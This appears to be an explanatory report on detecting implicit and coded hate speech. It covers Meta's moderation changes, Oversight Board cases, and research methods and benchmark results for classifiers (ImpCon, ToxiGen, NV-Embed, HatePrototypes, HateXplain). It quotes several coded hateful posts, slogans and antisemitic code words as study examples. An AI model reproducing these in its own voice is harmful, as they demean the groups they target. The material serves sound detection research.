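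Meta treats some words roughly the way the Board wanted it to treat flags. In a case about posts on migration, the Board asked Meta to add a Polish word for a Black person to its list of slurs. Meta decided in 2025 to class the word as a "proxy" for Black people instead. Users may still write it, but using it to attack Black people breaks the rules. This approach is harder to apply to flags because a flag can represent a political movement as well as a group of people.

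### New rules and less searching

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced broad changes to how it moderates speech. Its new Hateful Conduct rules let users call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta justified this exception by pointing to political and religious debate. The exception doesn't cover welcoming people's deaths, so it would not excuse the curtain post.

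The rules also contain the word "transgenderism", which the Board asked Meta to remove. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that the company was still "assessing feasibility" and declined to commit to the Board's three other recommendations in that case. The word matters because its "-ism" ending makes it sound like a doctrine, and Meta allows attacks on doctrines. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, argues that calling someone's identity a concept or ideology turns it into an opinion that others may debate.

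Meta also changed how it finds hateful posts. Its software used to search for violations and remove them without waiting for a complaint. In the case behind *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta told the Oversight Board that it now removes hateful posts in response to reports from users and selected partner organisations. It may still search proactively in countries in crisis or when it identifies a high-risk trend.

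User reports can work for a post like the curtain, which many readers understood and objected to. They work much less well for a dogwhistle, because readers who know the code often approve of it and other readers see nothing to report. The old system may not have caught many dogwhistles either. Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritize removing explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. The change has therefore probably weakened detection of implicit hate less than detection of open abuse.

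CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (November 2026) quoted the European Union's technology chief as saying that people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to flag illegal content. But easier reporting would not have helped in the curtain case, in which Meta's software closed ten of the twelve reports.

Meta removed far less after the change. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the company took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in early 2025, the lowest figure since 2018. It's unclear from that number alone how much of the drop came from looser rules, less searching, or fewer mistakes.

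Meta's own measures focus on mistaken enforcement. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the precision of Meta's enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content posted in a quarter. Since most content breaks no rule, that share would be tiny under almost any policy.

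Neither figure covers hateful posts that Meta failed to remove. Meta also estimates the prevalence of violating content, but that estimate depends on how reviewers label a sample of posts. If they clear posts like the curtain post, those posts count as non-violating.

Outside groups have tried to measure the effects. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The same week, eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) described a watchdog's findings on abuse of American politicians, including explicit calls for murder. These findings concern open abuse and are weak evidence about coded posts. Meta denies that its changes caused a rise in antisemitic content, as The Jerusalem Post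 reports in *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

### Later cases: cartoons and monkey emojis

Besides the curtain post, Meta left up other implicitly hateful posts until the Board asked about them. The Oversight Board's *Media conspiracy cartoon* (2024) concerns a caricature of a Jewish man holding a music box labelled "media", with a monkey labelled "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on his shoulder. The picture implies that Jewish people control both the press and Black protesters. In the Board's *Hateful memes video montage* (2024), the user's caption suggested that they expected Meta to remove the post. These cases show that such errors recur, but not how often, because the Board chooses which appeals to hear.

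The Board's emoji decision of February 2026 covers two posts from May 2025, after Meta changed its policy. In the first, a Brazilian user posted a film scene in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Labels identified the characters as Barcelona and Real Madrid, other text mentioned boys rising in Brazilian football, and the caption was a monkey emoji. The viewer had to infer that the monkey stood for young Black players. In the second, an Instagram user in Ireland had filmed herself condemning a racist incident in the street, and someone replied that they looked forward to "glorious fun" outside with all the monkeys, using the emoji in place of a word for Black people.

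Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment. Meta's classifier judged the Brazilian post acceptable, and a routing fault sent it to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. The classifier took no action on the Irish comment because it could not confidently identify its language as English. When users appealed, human reviewers left both up, although Meta's guidance listed the monkey emoji as a possible comparison between people and animals.

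A ban on the emoji would have been a poor remedy. The Board looked at the 150 public posts with the emoji that got the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram over a year. Most were videos of monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users used the emoji as an insult, some were reporting racism they had experienced, and others, who appeared to be Black themselves, were joking. The same problem arose with "Skype" on Twitter.

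Meta told the Board that it now uses language models to give a second opinion, mainly on posts that its systems have already flagged for removal. Used this way, the models can keep harmless posts from being removed but can't catch hateful posts that the classifier has missed, so they would not have helped with the curtain or monkey posts. The company has since announced wider use. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), updated in April 2026, says that more advanced AI will work alongside classifiers and human reviewers because it adapts better to changing code words, slang and emoji meanings. Meta credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026, but it has reported no similar improvement for hateful content.

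### The free-expression objection

Platforms that act on implied meanings will sometimes misread them, and may silence satirists, members of the targeted group making dark jokes, or users with unpopular political views. As with dogwhistles, a writer accused of a hidden meaning can't easily prove innocence. Moderators also work quickly, often without knowing much about the writer. Meta relied on a version of this argument when it refused to change its guidance on flags.

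The curtain post may well have been lawful under Polish hate speech law, which did not protect LGBT people, so the objection to removing lawful speech applies to it. Meta is a private company and can set stricter rules than a government can, but it is large enough that its rules affect what millions of people can discuss.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, often criticises platforms for removing lawful speech. In the Polish case, though, it criticised Meta's automated systems for not prioritising the post for human review. The group said this was a common fault that had worsened during the pandemic, when Meta had fewer moderators. Supporters of free expression can oppose leaving implied hate online and want a person to review difficult posts before a platform decides.

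GLAAD answered the satire argument by saying that people who post hateful memes routinely defend them as humour. In its comments to the Board, it used the term "malign creativity", which researchers at the Wilson Center, an American think tank, coined for abuse through coded language and changing memes. The Board agreed that humour can't serve as a cover for hate speech. It noted that the curtain post mentioned the suicide rate only to celebrate it, whereas satire on the subject would normally include some criticism.

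In *Policy recommendations regarding Meta Oversight Board cases involving coded language*, CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, asks Meta to act against coded references to Jewish people while balancing enforcement with free expression. CyberWell lists the word "juice" and emojis of a juice box, a pig and a rat. Like the dogwhistle glossary, the list could help train reviewers but would make a bad filter.

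The Board doesn't treat all hostility to transgender people as hate speech. In April 2025 it agreed with Meta's decision to leave up two videos that a rule against every implied insult would have removed. One showed a transgender woman being challenged in a women's bathroom, and the other showed a transgender athlete winning a race. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* reports that the captions or speakers referred to the two people as male. According to NZ Herald, Meta had reasoned that the posts didn't specifically call for excluding transgender people.

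The Board counted at least five warning signs: the pun, the "spring cleaning" line, the profile, the number of complaints, and the number of complaints relative to the post's small audience. The complaints are the weakest evidence, because opponents can organise to report a lawful post. The other three are much stronger, since each makes an innocent reading of the others less likely. If a user with an empty profile posted the imagined picture of the curtain in a bin, the only clues would be "spring cleaning" and a heart. A platform that removed every such post would also remove some political opinions.

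## Reading words in context: embeddings trained on implicit hate

Each clue in the curtain post changed how a reader interpreted the others. A word list can't combine clues like that because it checks one entry at a time. Contextual embeddings let software do this to a limited extent, since the numbers that represent a word depend on the words around it.

### One word, two vectors

Older language software gave every word a single fixed vector, a list of numbers worked out from all the sentences in which the word appeared. Words with similar surroundings got similar vectors, so "pest" ended up near "weed" and "vermin". But "pest" had the same vector in both of these invented sentences:

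- "Slugs are the worst pest on our allotment."
- "Immigrants are the worst pest in our town."

The second sentence dehumanises people by likening them to animals that gardeners kill. The fixed vector for "pest" can't reflect the difference.

Transformers such as BERT also begin with one fixed vector per word, but they then recompute it in a step called attention. To update "pest", the program scores how relevant each word in the sentence is to it. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the words' vectors:

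weight of word j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

new vector = Σ (weight of word j × vector of word j)

The score sⱼ is roughly the dot product of the two words' vectors, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

In a simplified example, each vector has only two numbers, the first high for words about gardens and animals and the second high for words about people. "Pest" is (1, 1), "slugs" is (2, 0) and "immigrants" is (0, 2), and the other words are left out. In the first sentence, "pest" scores 2 with "slugs" and 2 with itself, so each gets a weight of one half, and the new vector for "pest" is (1.5, 0.5). In the second sentence, the same calculation with "immigrants" gives (0.5, 1.5), so "pest" now has a different vector in each sentence.

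In a real model, training determines how the program computes the scores, and the individual numbers have no such clear meaning. The standard small version of BERT uses 768 numbers per word and repeats the process in 12 layers, so one word can affect another indirectly, through a third word.

### Fitting a classifier on top

The program then needs one vector for the whole text. It can average the word vectors, or use the vector of a special marker that BERT places at the start. A small classifier turns this vector, h, into a probability that the text is hateful:

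p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If w is (−2, 2), b is 0 and the new vector for "pest" represents the whole sentence, the classifier gives the slug sentence a 0.12 probability of being hateful and the immigrant sentence 0.88. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The loss for the immigrant sentence, which is hateful, is therefore 0.13. It would have been 2.13 if the classifier had given that sentence a probability of 0.12.

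Developers can train only the small classifier (linear probing) or train the embedding model as well (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can change the vectors, so it can teach the model distinctions that its original training didn't emphasise.

This toy classifier would also flag "The mayor apologised for calling immigrants a pest", because it contains the same two telling words. A real model has enough numbers to separate the two cases, but learns to do so only if its training posts include enough of both.

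### Scores that fall on another dataset

A classifier of this kind usually does well on posts from the collection that supplied its training data. Kim, Park and Han (2022), in *Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection using Contrastive Learning*, tested what happens elsewhere. They fine-tuned BERT on each of three datasets and tested it on all three. Besides the Latent Hatred corpus they used Social Bias Frames, a set of posts labelled for offensiveness, and DynaHate, which contains sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier. The table shows F1:

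| Trained on | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 0.777 | 0.568 | 0.531 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.596 | 0.838 | 0.603 |
| DynaHate | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.788 |

The smallest drop is 12.5 points, and the largest is almost 25. HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on comments from banned Reddit communities, did little better. After fine-tuning on Latent Hatred, it scored 0.764 on that dataset, 0.587 on Social Bias Frames and 0.547 on DynaHate.

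*Learn from Failure* (2025) attributes the drop to ordinary training, which rewards a model for using any feature that happens to correlate with a label in the training data. The words "football" and "commentator" in Waseem and Hovy's tweets were such features. Some of the drop also occurs because the datasets label different things. Social Bias Frames marks posts as offensive whether or not they attack a protected group, so even a model that had learned the Latent Hatred labels perfectly would lose points on it.

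### Pulling together posts that mean the same

Two hateful posts can mean the same thing while sharing almost no words. In the Latent Hatred corpus, annotators gave "My world orbits around whites as it should" and "make america white again" the same implied statement, that people of color are inferior to white people. Kim, Park and Han used such statements to train BERT in a method they called ImpCon.

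ImpCon is a form of contrastive training, which moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Each post gets a partner. For a hateful post it is the implied statement. For a harmless post it is a copy of the post in which a program has swapped about 30% of the words for synonyms. The loss for one post is:

ℓ = −log [ exp(h · h₊ / τ) / Σ exp(h · hₖ / τ) ]

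Here h is the post's vector and h₊ is its partner's. All the vectors are scaled to length 1, so their dot products are cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1. The sum runs over every other text in the batch, the small group of texts that the program processes together. The temperature τ controls how heavily the loss penalises non-partner texts whose vectors are close to h.

Take a batch of one hateful post and one harmless post, each with its partner. These are invented similarities between the hateful post and the other three texts, before and after training:

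| Compared with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Its implied statement | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The harmless post | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The reworded harmless post | 0.4 | 0.0 |

With τ at 0.5, the three terms before training are exp(0.6), exp(1.0) and exp(0.8), or 1.82, 2.72 and 2.23. The loss is −log(1.82 / 6.77), or 1.31. After training, the terms are 4.06, 1.22 and 1.00, and the loss falls to 0.44. With τ at 0.1, the loss before training would have been 2.41, because a smaller τ magnifies the amount by which the harmless post's similarity exceeds the implied statement's.

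The program adds this loss to the classifier's cross-entropy loss, and a setting controls how much each counts. One flaw is that the formula treats every text except the partner as unrelated. If two posts with the same implied meaning land in one batch, it pushes them apart while pulling each towards its own copy of the statement.

The method changed the vectors as intended. On pairs held out from training, the average similarity between a post and its implied statement rose from 0.27 to 0.68. The effect on detection was smaller. When Kim and colleagues trained on Latent Hatred, ImpCon raised BERT's F1 on Social Bias Frames from 0.568 to 0.607 and on DynaHate from 0.531 to 0.579. Their headline improvement of up to 9.1% is relative to the old score and amounts to less than 5 points. This gain recovers about a fifth of what the model lost by moving to a new dataset.

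ImpCon also reduced false alarms much more than misses. On Social Bias Frames, wrongly flagged posts fell from 15.9% to 12.0% of all posts, but missed offensive posts fell only from 28.5% to 27.4%. The improved model still missed about half of the offensive posts. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of these attacked groups that rarely appear in the training data. One missed post was a joke about people with anorexia, and the word "anorexic" never occurs in the Latent Hatred training tweets.

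Later teams chose the pairs differently. *Learn from Failure* first trains an ordinary model and uses its mistakes to identify the misleading features the model relied on. It then pulls together posts that have the same label but differ in those features. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, push each post away from the most similar posts with the opposite label. Their method, LAHN, needs no implied statements, so it is easier to apply to a new dataset.

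### Training sentences written by a machine

Contrastive training can't make up for groups that are missing from the data, and collecting implicit hate from real posts is slow. *ToxiGen* (2022) instead used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 English sentences about 13 minority groups, aiming for equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences about each group. Most of the toxic sentences contain no slur or swear word.

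The balance is meant to stop classifiers from treating a group's name as a sign of abuse, a fault that Dixon and colleagues had found in toxicity models. Fine-tuning existing hate speech classifiers on the sentences improved their performance on three datasets of human-written posts. Annotators who checked a sample thought that people had written 90.5% of its machine-written examples.

ToxiGen's labels are weaker than its sentences. Most record what GPT-3 was prompted to write, and no person checked whether it did. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which relabelled parts of five toxicity datasets, found ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" for this reason. People also found the sentences hard to judge. Kath, Badhe and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) that ToxiGen's own annotators agreed only moderately on whether a sentence was harmful,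 what its writer intended and whether it used a stereotype.

Some users have therefore kept only a small part of the dataset. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) describes a 1,608-row version of the human-checked sample that drops sentences with low toxicity scores or disagreement among annotators. This filtering gives cleaner labels but removes the ambiguous sentences, which are the most important ones for training a detector of implicit hate.

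Noisy labels do less harm in training than in testing. *ConPrompt* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used ToxiGen for contrastive training of BERT, then fine-tuned the model on human-written posts. The resulting detector was one of the strongest on Social Bias Frames, with a macro F1 of 88.85 out of 100.

### Larger, general-purpose embeddings

All these methods start from BERT or a close relative. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) tried four newer embedding models instead: E5 (560 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model), Stella (1.5 billion), Jasper (2 billion) and NV-Embed (7 billion). BERT has about 110 million. Developers train the newer models contrastively on huge amounts of varied text so that a single model can serve many tasks.

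The method is simple. The program puts a short instruction to classify the text as hate or no hate in front of each post, computes one vector for the whole text, and passes it to a small two-layer classifier. Cheremetiev and colleagues then fine-tuned the system on labelled posts, without any special contrastive step, implied statements or outside knowledge. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Posts | Hateful |
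|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred, without explicit hate | 18,666 | 5,460 |
| Social Bias Frames | 44,781 | 24,048 |
| DynaHate | 41,144 | 22,175 |
| ToxiGen, human-checked part | 9,900 | 3,774 |

The next table shows macro F1 for models that had trained only on Latent Hatred, averaged over five runs. It compares the best new model with the best earlier method that had a published score:

| Tested on | Earlier best | New best | Gain |
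|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 80.58 (LAHN) | 81.68 (Jasper) | 1.10 |
| Social Bias Frames | 67.88 (ConPrompt) | 76.96 (NV-Embed) | 9.08 |
| DynaHate | 63.10 (*Learn from Failure*) | 72.62 (NV-Embed) | 9.52 |
| ToxiGen | 64.49 (LAHN) | 84.84 (NV-Embed) | 20.35 |

The gains are small on familiar data and much larger on unfamiliar data. On Social Bias Frames, the best new model scored 1.83 points below ConPrompt when both had trained on that dataset. After training on tweets from extremists, NV-Embed scored higher on ToxiGen than on the extremists' tweets, which suggests that ToxiGen's sentences are easier to classify.

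The 20.35-point gain on ToxiGen is the least representative figure in the table. Only two of the earlier methods, LAHN and ImpCon, had a published score there, so there are fewer methods to compare against than on the other datasets. ToxiGen's labels also depend partly on another model, because a sentence counts as hateful if a human toxicity score and a machine's score add up to more than 5.5. The gains of about 9 points on human-written posts are better evidence, and they are still roughly twice what ImpCon achieved.

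NV-Embed is about 64 times as large as BERT, but its size explains only part of the improvement. Cheremetiev and colleagues gave the same treatment to three general language models of similar size. The best of them on ToxiGen, Qwen3-8B, scored 71.35 there, but its scores on the human-written sets, 63.95 on Social Bias Frames and 56.65 on DynaHate, were no better than those of the BERT-based methods. The contrastive training that embedding models receive therefore also seems to matter. NV-Embed reached 76.57 on ToxiGen even when only the small classifier on top was trained on hate speech.

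The choice of training data also matters. E5 scored 71.25 on ToxiGen after training on Latent Hatred and 75.09 after training on Social Bias Frames. But the version trained on Social Bias Frames scored only 58.72 on Latent Hatred, evidently because training on offensive jokes doesn't prepare a model for the way white nationalists write about politics.

Test posts may have leaked into the embedding models' original training text, which would inflate the scores. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of the four datasets in the models' training documentation, so direct training on them is unlikely, but the text that developers collected from the web could still include copies of the posts.

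The larger models also cost more to run. On one powerful graphics processor, E5 classified 1,225 posts a second and NV-Embed 184. Classifying the 375 million tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected for a single day would take about 4 of these processors running all day with E5 and about 24 with NV-Embed. A large platform could afford either, but NV-Embed would be expensive for a small forum.

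False alarms are a bigger obstacle. On Latent Hatred, NV-Embed caught 79.5% of the hateful tweets and flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues estimate, those rates would produce about 230 correct flags and 14,200 false alarms per 100,000 tweets. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because most harmless tweets in the corpus come from extremist accounts and are harder to judge than ordinary ones. But the false alarm rate would have to fall to about a sixtieth of 14.3% before half of the flags were correct.

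### What the classifier still got wrong

Cheremetiev and colleagues read the tweets that NV-Embed misclassified with high confidence. The model reliably detected calls to deport immigrants, which are numerous and similarly worded in the corpus. It missed a tweet saying that the "ebt marts" on Martin Luther King Drive in Macon, Georgia, were wrapped in anti-theft caging. To see that this tweet implies Black people steal, a reader has to know that EBT cards pay out food benefits and that American streets with that name often run through Black neighbourhoods.

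Some of the errors probably came from wrong labels in the corpus. For example, NV-Embed flagged a tweet that blamed Jews for a "white-guilt concept" that it said was ruining Western societies, but the corpus labels the tweet harmless.

The classifier also depends heavily on the names of groups. The researchers gave it the same short insult, that a group is stupid, with different names in it:

| Group | Probability of hate |
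|---|---|
| Jews | 0.69 |
| Muslims | 0.68 |
| Black people | 0.65 |
| Gay people | 0.55 |
| White people | 0.53 |
| "They" | 0.41 |

The low score for "they" is reasonable, because the sentence names no protected group. The other differences are hard to defend, since the insult is the same each time. A platform that removed posts scoring 0.6 or higher would delete the sentence about Muslims and keep the one about gay people. On real tweets, the classifier tended to flag harmless posts about Jews or immigration and miss hateful ones about the American far right. Context has reduced the bias towards group names that Dixon and colleagues described, but hasn't removed it.

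### Comparing a post with an average

Fine-tuning a model for every new kind of hate takes time and labelled data. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, tried a shortcut. They take a model that someone has already fine-tuned on one hate speech dataset, run some labelled examples through it, and average the resulting vectors for each class:

μ(hate) = average of the vectors of the hateful examples

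μ(not hate) = average of the vectors of the harmless examples

The program compares a new post's vector with the two averages and gives the post the label of the one with the higher cosine similarity. In the toy example above, the averages are (0.5, 1.5) for hateful posts and (1.5, 0.5) for harmless ones. A post at (0.8, 1.2) has similarities of 0.96 and 0.79 to them, respectively, so the program labels it hateful. This method doesn't change the model. The main tests used 500 examples per class, but averages built from 50 did almost as well.

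Using class averages helped most when a model was fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on a very different one. BERT fine-tuned on HateXplain, a set of mostly explicit posts, scored about 43 on Social Bias Frames with its ordinary classifier and 71.4 with class averages. The same model gained much less on Latent Hatred, rising from about 58 to 61.5. BERT fine-tuned on Latent Hatred scored 73.8 on that dataset with class averages.

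These comparisons favour the averages somewhat, because the averages used labelled examples from the new dataset and the ordinary classifier did not. The results suggest that 50 to 500 examples per class are worth having, and that averaging them takes little computation. Averaging also improved ready-made safety filters. It raised the macro F1 of Llama Guard 3, a small model that Meta built to screen text for unsafe content, from 52.7 to 62.3 on Latent Hatred.

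Proskurina and colleagues also reversed the test, fine-tuning a model on the target dataset and taking the averages from a different dataset. How well this worked depended on the model. When averages from one of the two implicit datasets replaced those from the other, BERT kept 96.7% of its usual score, but OPT, a model of about the same size, kept only 64.0%.

Incitement was the weakest category. Models trained on other datasets correctly labelled only 40% to 58% of the incitement tweets in Latent Hatred. Two of the tweets they missed were "White Alabama is counting on you" and "If other races can have self-care, whites can too." Both are friendly in tone, and neither insults anyone. Their effect depends on the reader already believing that white people are under threat.

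The researchers also used the averages to save computing power by stopping at an early layer once a post was clearly closer to one average than the other. This cut the work by about 20% with little loss in performance. They conclude that implicit hate needs more layers than explicit hate, but their figures support this only in part. The program stopped later on Social Bias Frames than on HateXplain, but OPT stopped earlier on Latent Hatred than on any other dataset. The first layer alone was not enough, as BERT's macro F1 on Latent Hatred was 52.4 after one layer and 73.8 after all twelve.

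### Adding what the post leaves out

Many of the remaining errors, like the one about the shops in Macon, come from missing knowledge. One response is to have a language model write the background. Gemini's notes added three points to the macro F1 of Brook and Markov's system on Latent Hatred. The system did best when it computed separate vectors for the post and the note and gave both to the classifier. When Gemini instead worked the background into the post itself, the score fell to 71, below the result with no background.

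The notes were also about four and a half times as long as the posts, which can drown out the original. Brook and Markov counted 158 hateful posts that their classifier caught without a note and missed with one. Several were short and openly violent, and the calm notes apparently made them seem more descriptive. Another 187 harmless posts were classified correctly without a note and wrongly flagged with one. Together these are about 8% of the test set, so many decisions changed even though the net gain was fairly small.

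Cheremetiev and colleagues gained even less from adding background. They had a version of Llama 2 without safety restrictions write a note of up to 150 words on each tweet, and added the notes to a BERT model that had been trained on tweets. Macro F1 rose from 77.06 to 77.34, which is less than the variation between runs. They then added an estimate of each tweet's emotions and tried four ways of combining the inputs, but the best result was 77.77. Some notes contained no background. For a tweet that mocked white liberals and ended "words fail me", the note explained the tweet word by word, including what "fail" suggested about the writer.

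Wang and colleagues, who sort posts by the information a reader needs, offer a reason for such weak results. Retrieved facts can distract from sarcasm, while reasoning without facts tends to produce invented ones. Adding the same kind of note to every post will therefore make some posts easier to classify and others harder.

Lee, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *AmpleHate*, add no outside text. They start from the idea that a human reader first finds the target of a remark and then works out what the sentence does to it. Their program uses an existing tool to find names of groups, organisations, places and events. It then computes, with attention, how strongly the vector for the whole sentence relates to those names and to itself, and adds the result back in:

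z = h + λr

Here h is the sentence's vector, r is the result of the attention step, and λ is a number between 0.5 and 1.5. The classifier takes z as input instead of h.

AmpleHate raised BERT's macro F1 on Latent Hatred from 77.70 to 81.94. Its average gain across seven datasets was 6.87 points, but most of that came from a set of posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, where the score rose from 44.78 to 75.17. Ordinary BERT did no better on those posts than a program that never flags anything, so it had probably learned nothing useful. The average gain on the other six datasets was about 3 points.

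In their "combined" experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one AmpleHate model on all seven datasets and then tested it on each. This shows that a single model can handle several known sources. They did not test AmpleHate on a dataset that was absent from its training, so there is little evidence of how it would handle an unknown one.

On Latent Hatred, finding names raised the score by only 0.22 points on its own, and the full gain came only when it was combined with the sentence-level signal. The method will probably help less when the text doesn't refer to its target by name. "Muslims" and "Mexico" are names, but "women" and "that family" are not, so the program may have only the sentence-level signal for a sexist remark or a sneer at the neighbours.

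### New events

A cross-dataset test is a poor substitute for a test on new events, because the datasets are old. Cheremetiev and colleagues' embedding models came out several years after the Latent Hatred tweets, and the models' training text probably includes news reports and arguments that explain the slogans and scandals in those tweets. It would not explain a code word or rumour that appeared last week, so even the scores on unfamiliar datasets are likely to be higher than the models would achieve on a live platform.

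Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024), in *KTCR*, note that new social movements and political events produce patterns of hate that existing models may never have learned. A common response is to add examples of each new pattern to the training data. Class averages reduce the labelling this takes, since 50 labelled posts of each kind might be enough for a first version. But people still have to notice the new pattern, find the posts and agree on their labels. Proskurina and colleagues list agreement on labels among the limits of their own method, because annotators from different cultures often disagree about implicit hate.

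## Marking the words that decide: HateXplain

A moderator who gets a probability of 0.69 from a classifier can't tell which words produced it. The classifier may have reacted to an insult, or only to the word "Jews". For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked people to label posts and highlight the words behind each label. They used these highlights, called rationales, to train classifiers and to check which words the classifiers relied on.

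### Collecting the highlights

Mathew and colleagues searched Twitter and Gab for terms from existing word lists and kept 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If they chose either of the first two labels, they also named the groups that the post attacked and highlighted the words that justified the label. The majority decided:

| | Twitter | Gab |
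|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 708 | 5,227 |
| Offensive | 2,328 | 3,152 |
| Normal | 5,770 | 2,044 |
| No majority | 249 | 670 |

About 88% of the hate speech came from Gab, so a classifier could gain some accuracy just by recognising how Gab users write.

The workers often disagreed. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights, on a scale that works like kappa. Two workers' highlights on the same post overlapped by only 0.35 on average, where 1 means identical highlights.

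One post in the collection called supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic refugees "idiot liberal progressives". All three annotators highlighted "immigration" and "Islamic", but only one highlighted "idiot". That annotator labelled the post offensive, and the other two labelled it hate speech. The disagreement is about whom the post attacks, which matters because liberals are not a protected group and refugees usually are. The highlighted words are not enough to identify the target.

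### Highlights as training data

Mathew and colleagues turned the highlights into target attention weights for the model. They calculated the share of annotators who highlighted each word, then rescaled the shares so that they added up to 1 across the post. In normal posts, every word got the same weight.

Suppose all three annotators highlight "immigrants" and "lazy" in the invented sentence "Immigrants are lazy". The averages are 1, 0 and 1, and the usual rescaling formula, softmax, turns them into 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Training then adds a second term to the loss:

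L = L(label) + λ × L(attention)

L(attention) = −Σ aᵢ log âᵢ

Here aᵢ is the target weight of word i, âᵢ is the model's weight for it, and λ controls how much the highlights count. If the model's weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, with most of the attention on "are", the attention loss is 1.44. If they match the targets, the loss is 1.02, the lowest possible value for this sentence.

Mathew and colleagues applied this method to BERT and to a BiRNN, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions. They also measured bias with AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen abusive post above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. They calculated it for each target group in three ways, then combined the groups with an average that gives extra weight to those on which the model does worst:

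| | BiRNN | BiRNN with highlights | BERT | BERT with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.614 | 0.629 | 0.674 | 0.687 |
| AUC, both posts mention the group | 0.653 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| AUC, only the normal post does | 0.662 | 0.691 | 0.709 | 0.745 |
| AUC, only the abusive post does | 0.668 | 0.674 | 0.757 | 0.763 |

The highlights barely improved classification but reduced bias more clearly. The score in the third row, which is low when a model treats a group's name as a sign of abuse, rose by about three points for both models.

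### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers judge the words a model highlights by their plausibility, meaning how well they match the words people chose, and their faithfulness, meaning how much the model's decision depends on them. Highlights can meet either standard without meeting the other. For example, a model may highlight sensible words that had little effect on its decision.

In the invented sentence "Immigrants are lazy and they never help anyone," annotators might highlight "immigrants", "lazy", "never" and "help", while the model gives its highest weights to "immigrants", "lazy" and "anyone". The two sets share two of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.4. IoU F1, a common measure, counts a post as a match only if the overlap exceeds 0.5, so this post doesn't count. Token F1 gives partial credit. Two of the model's three words are right (precision 0.67), and they include two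 of the annotators' four (recall 0.50), so token F1 is 0.57.

Faithfulness needs no human highlights. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen label for the whole post x, and let r be the words the model highlighted:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the model gives the whole sentence a 0.80 probability of being hate speech. Without its three highlighted words, the sentence becomes "are and they never help", and the probability falls to 0.35. Comprehensiveness is the size of that drop, 0.45, and a high value is good because it means the removed words mattered. The highlighted words alone, "Immigrants lazy anyone", get 0.72. Sufficiency is the drop from 0.80 to 0.72, which is 0.08, and a low value is good because it means the highlighted words were nearly enough for the decision. Both tests use fragments that nobody would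 write, so the model's scores on them are only a rough guide to how it handles normal sentences.

### Good classifiers with poor highlights

Two later methods also train BERT on the HateXplain highlights. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022) describes masked rationale prediction, in which BERT first learns to guess hidden parts of the annotators' highlights and then learns the labels. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, push the weights of a single attention component, one of the 144 in BERT, towards the highlighted words. The table uses each model's attention weights as its highlights:

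| | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN with highlights | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT with highlights | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.699 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

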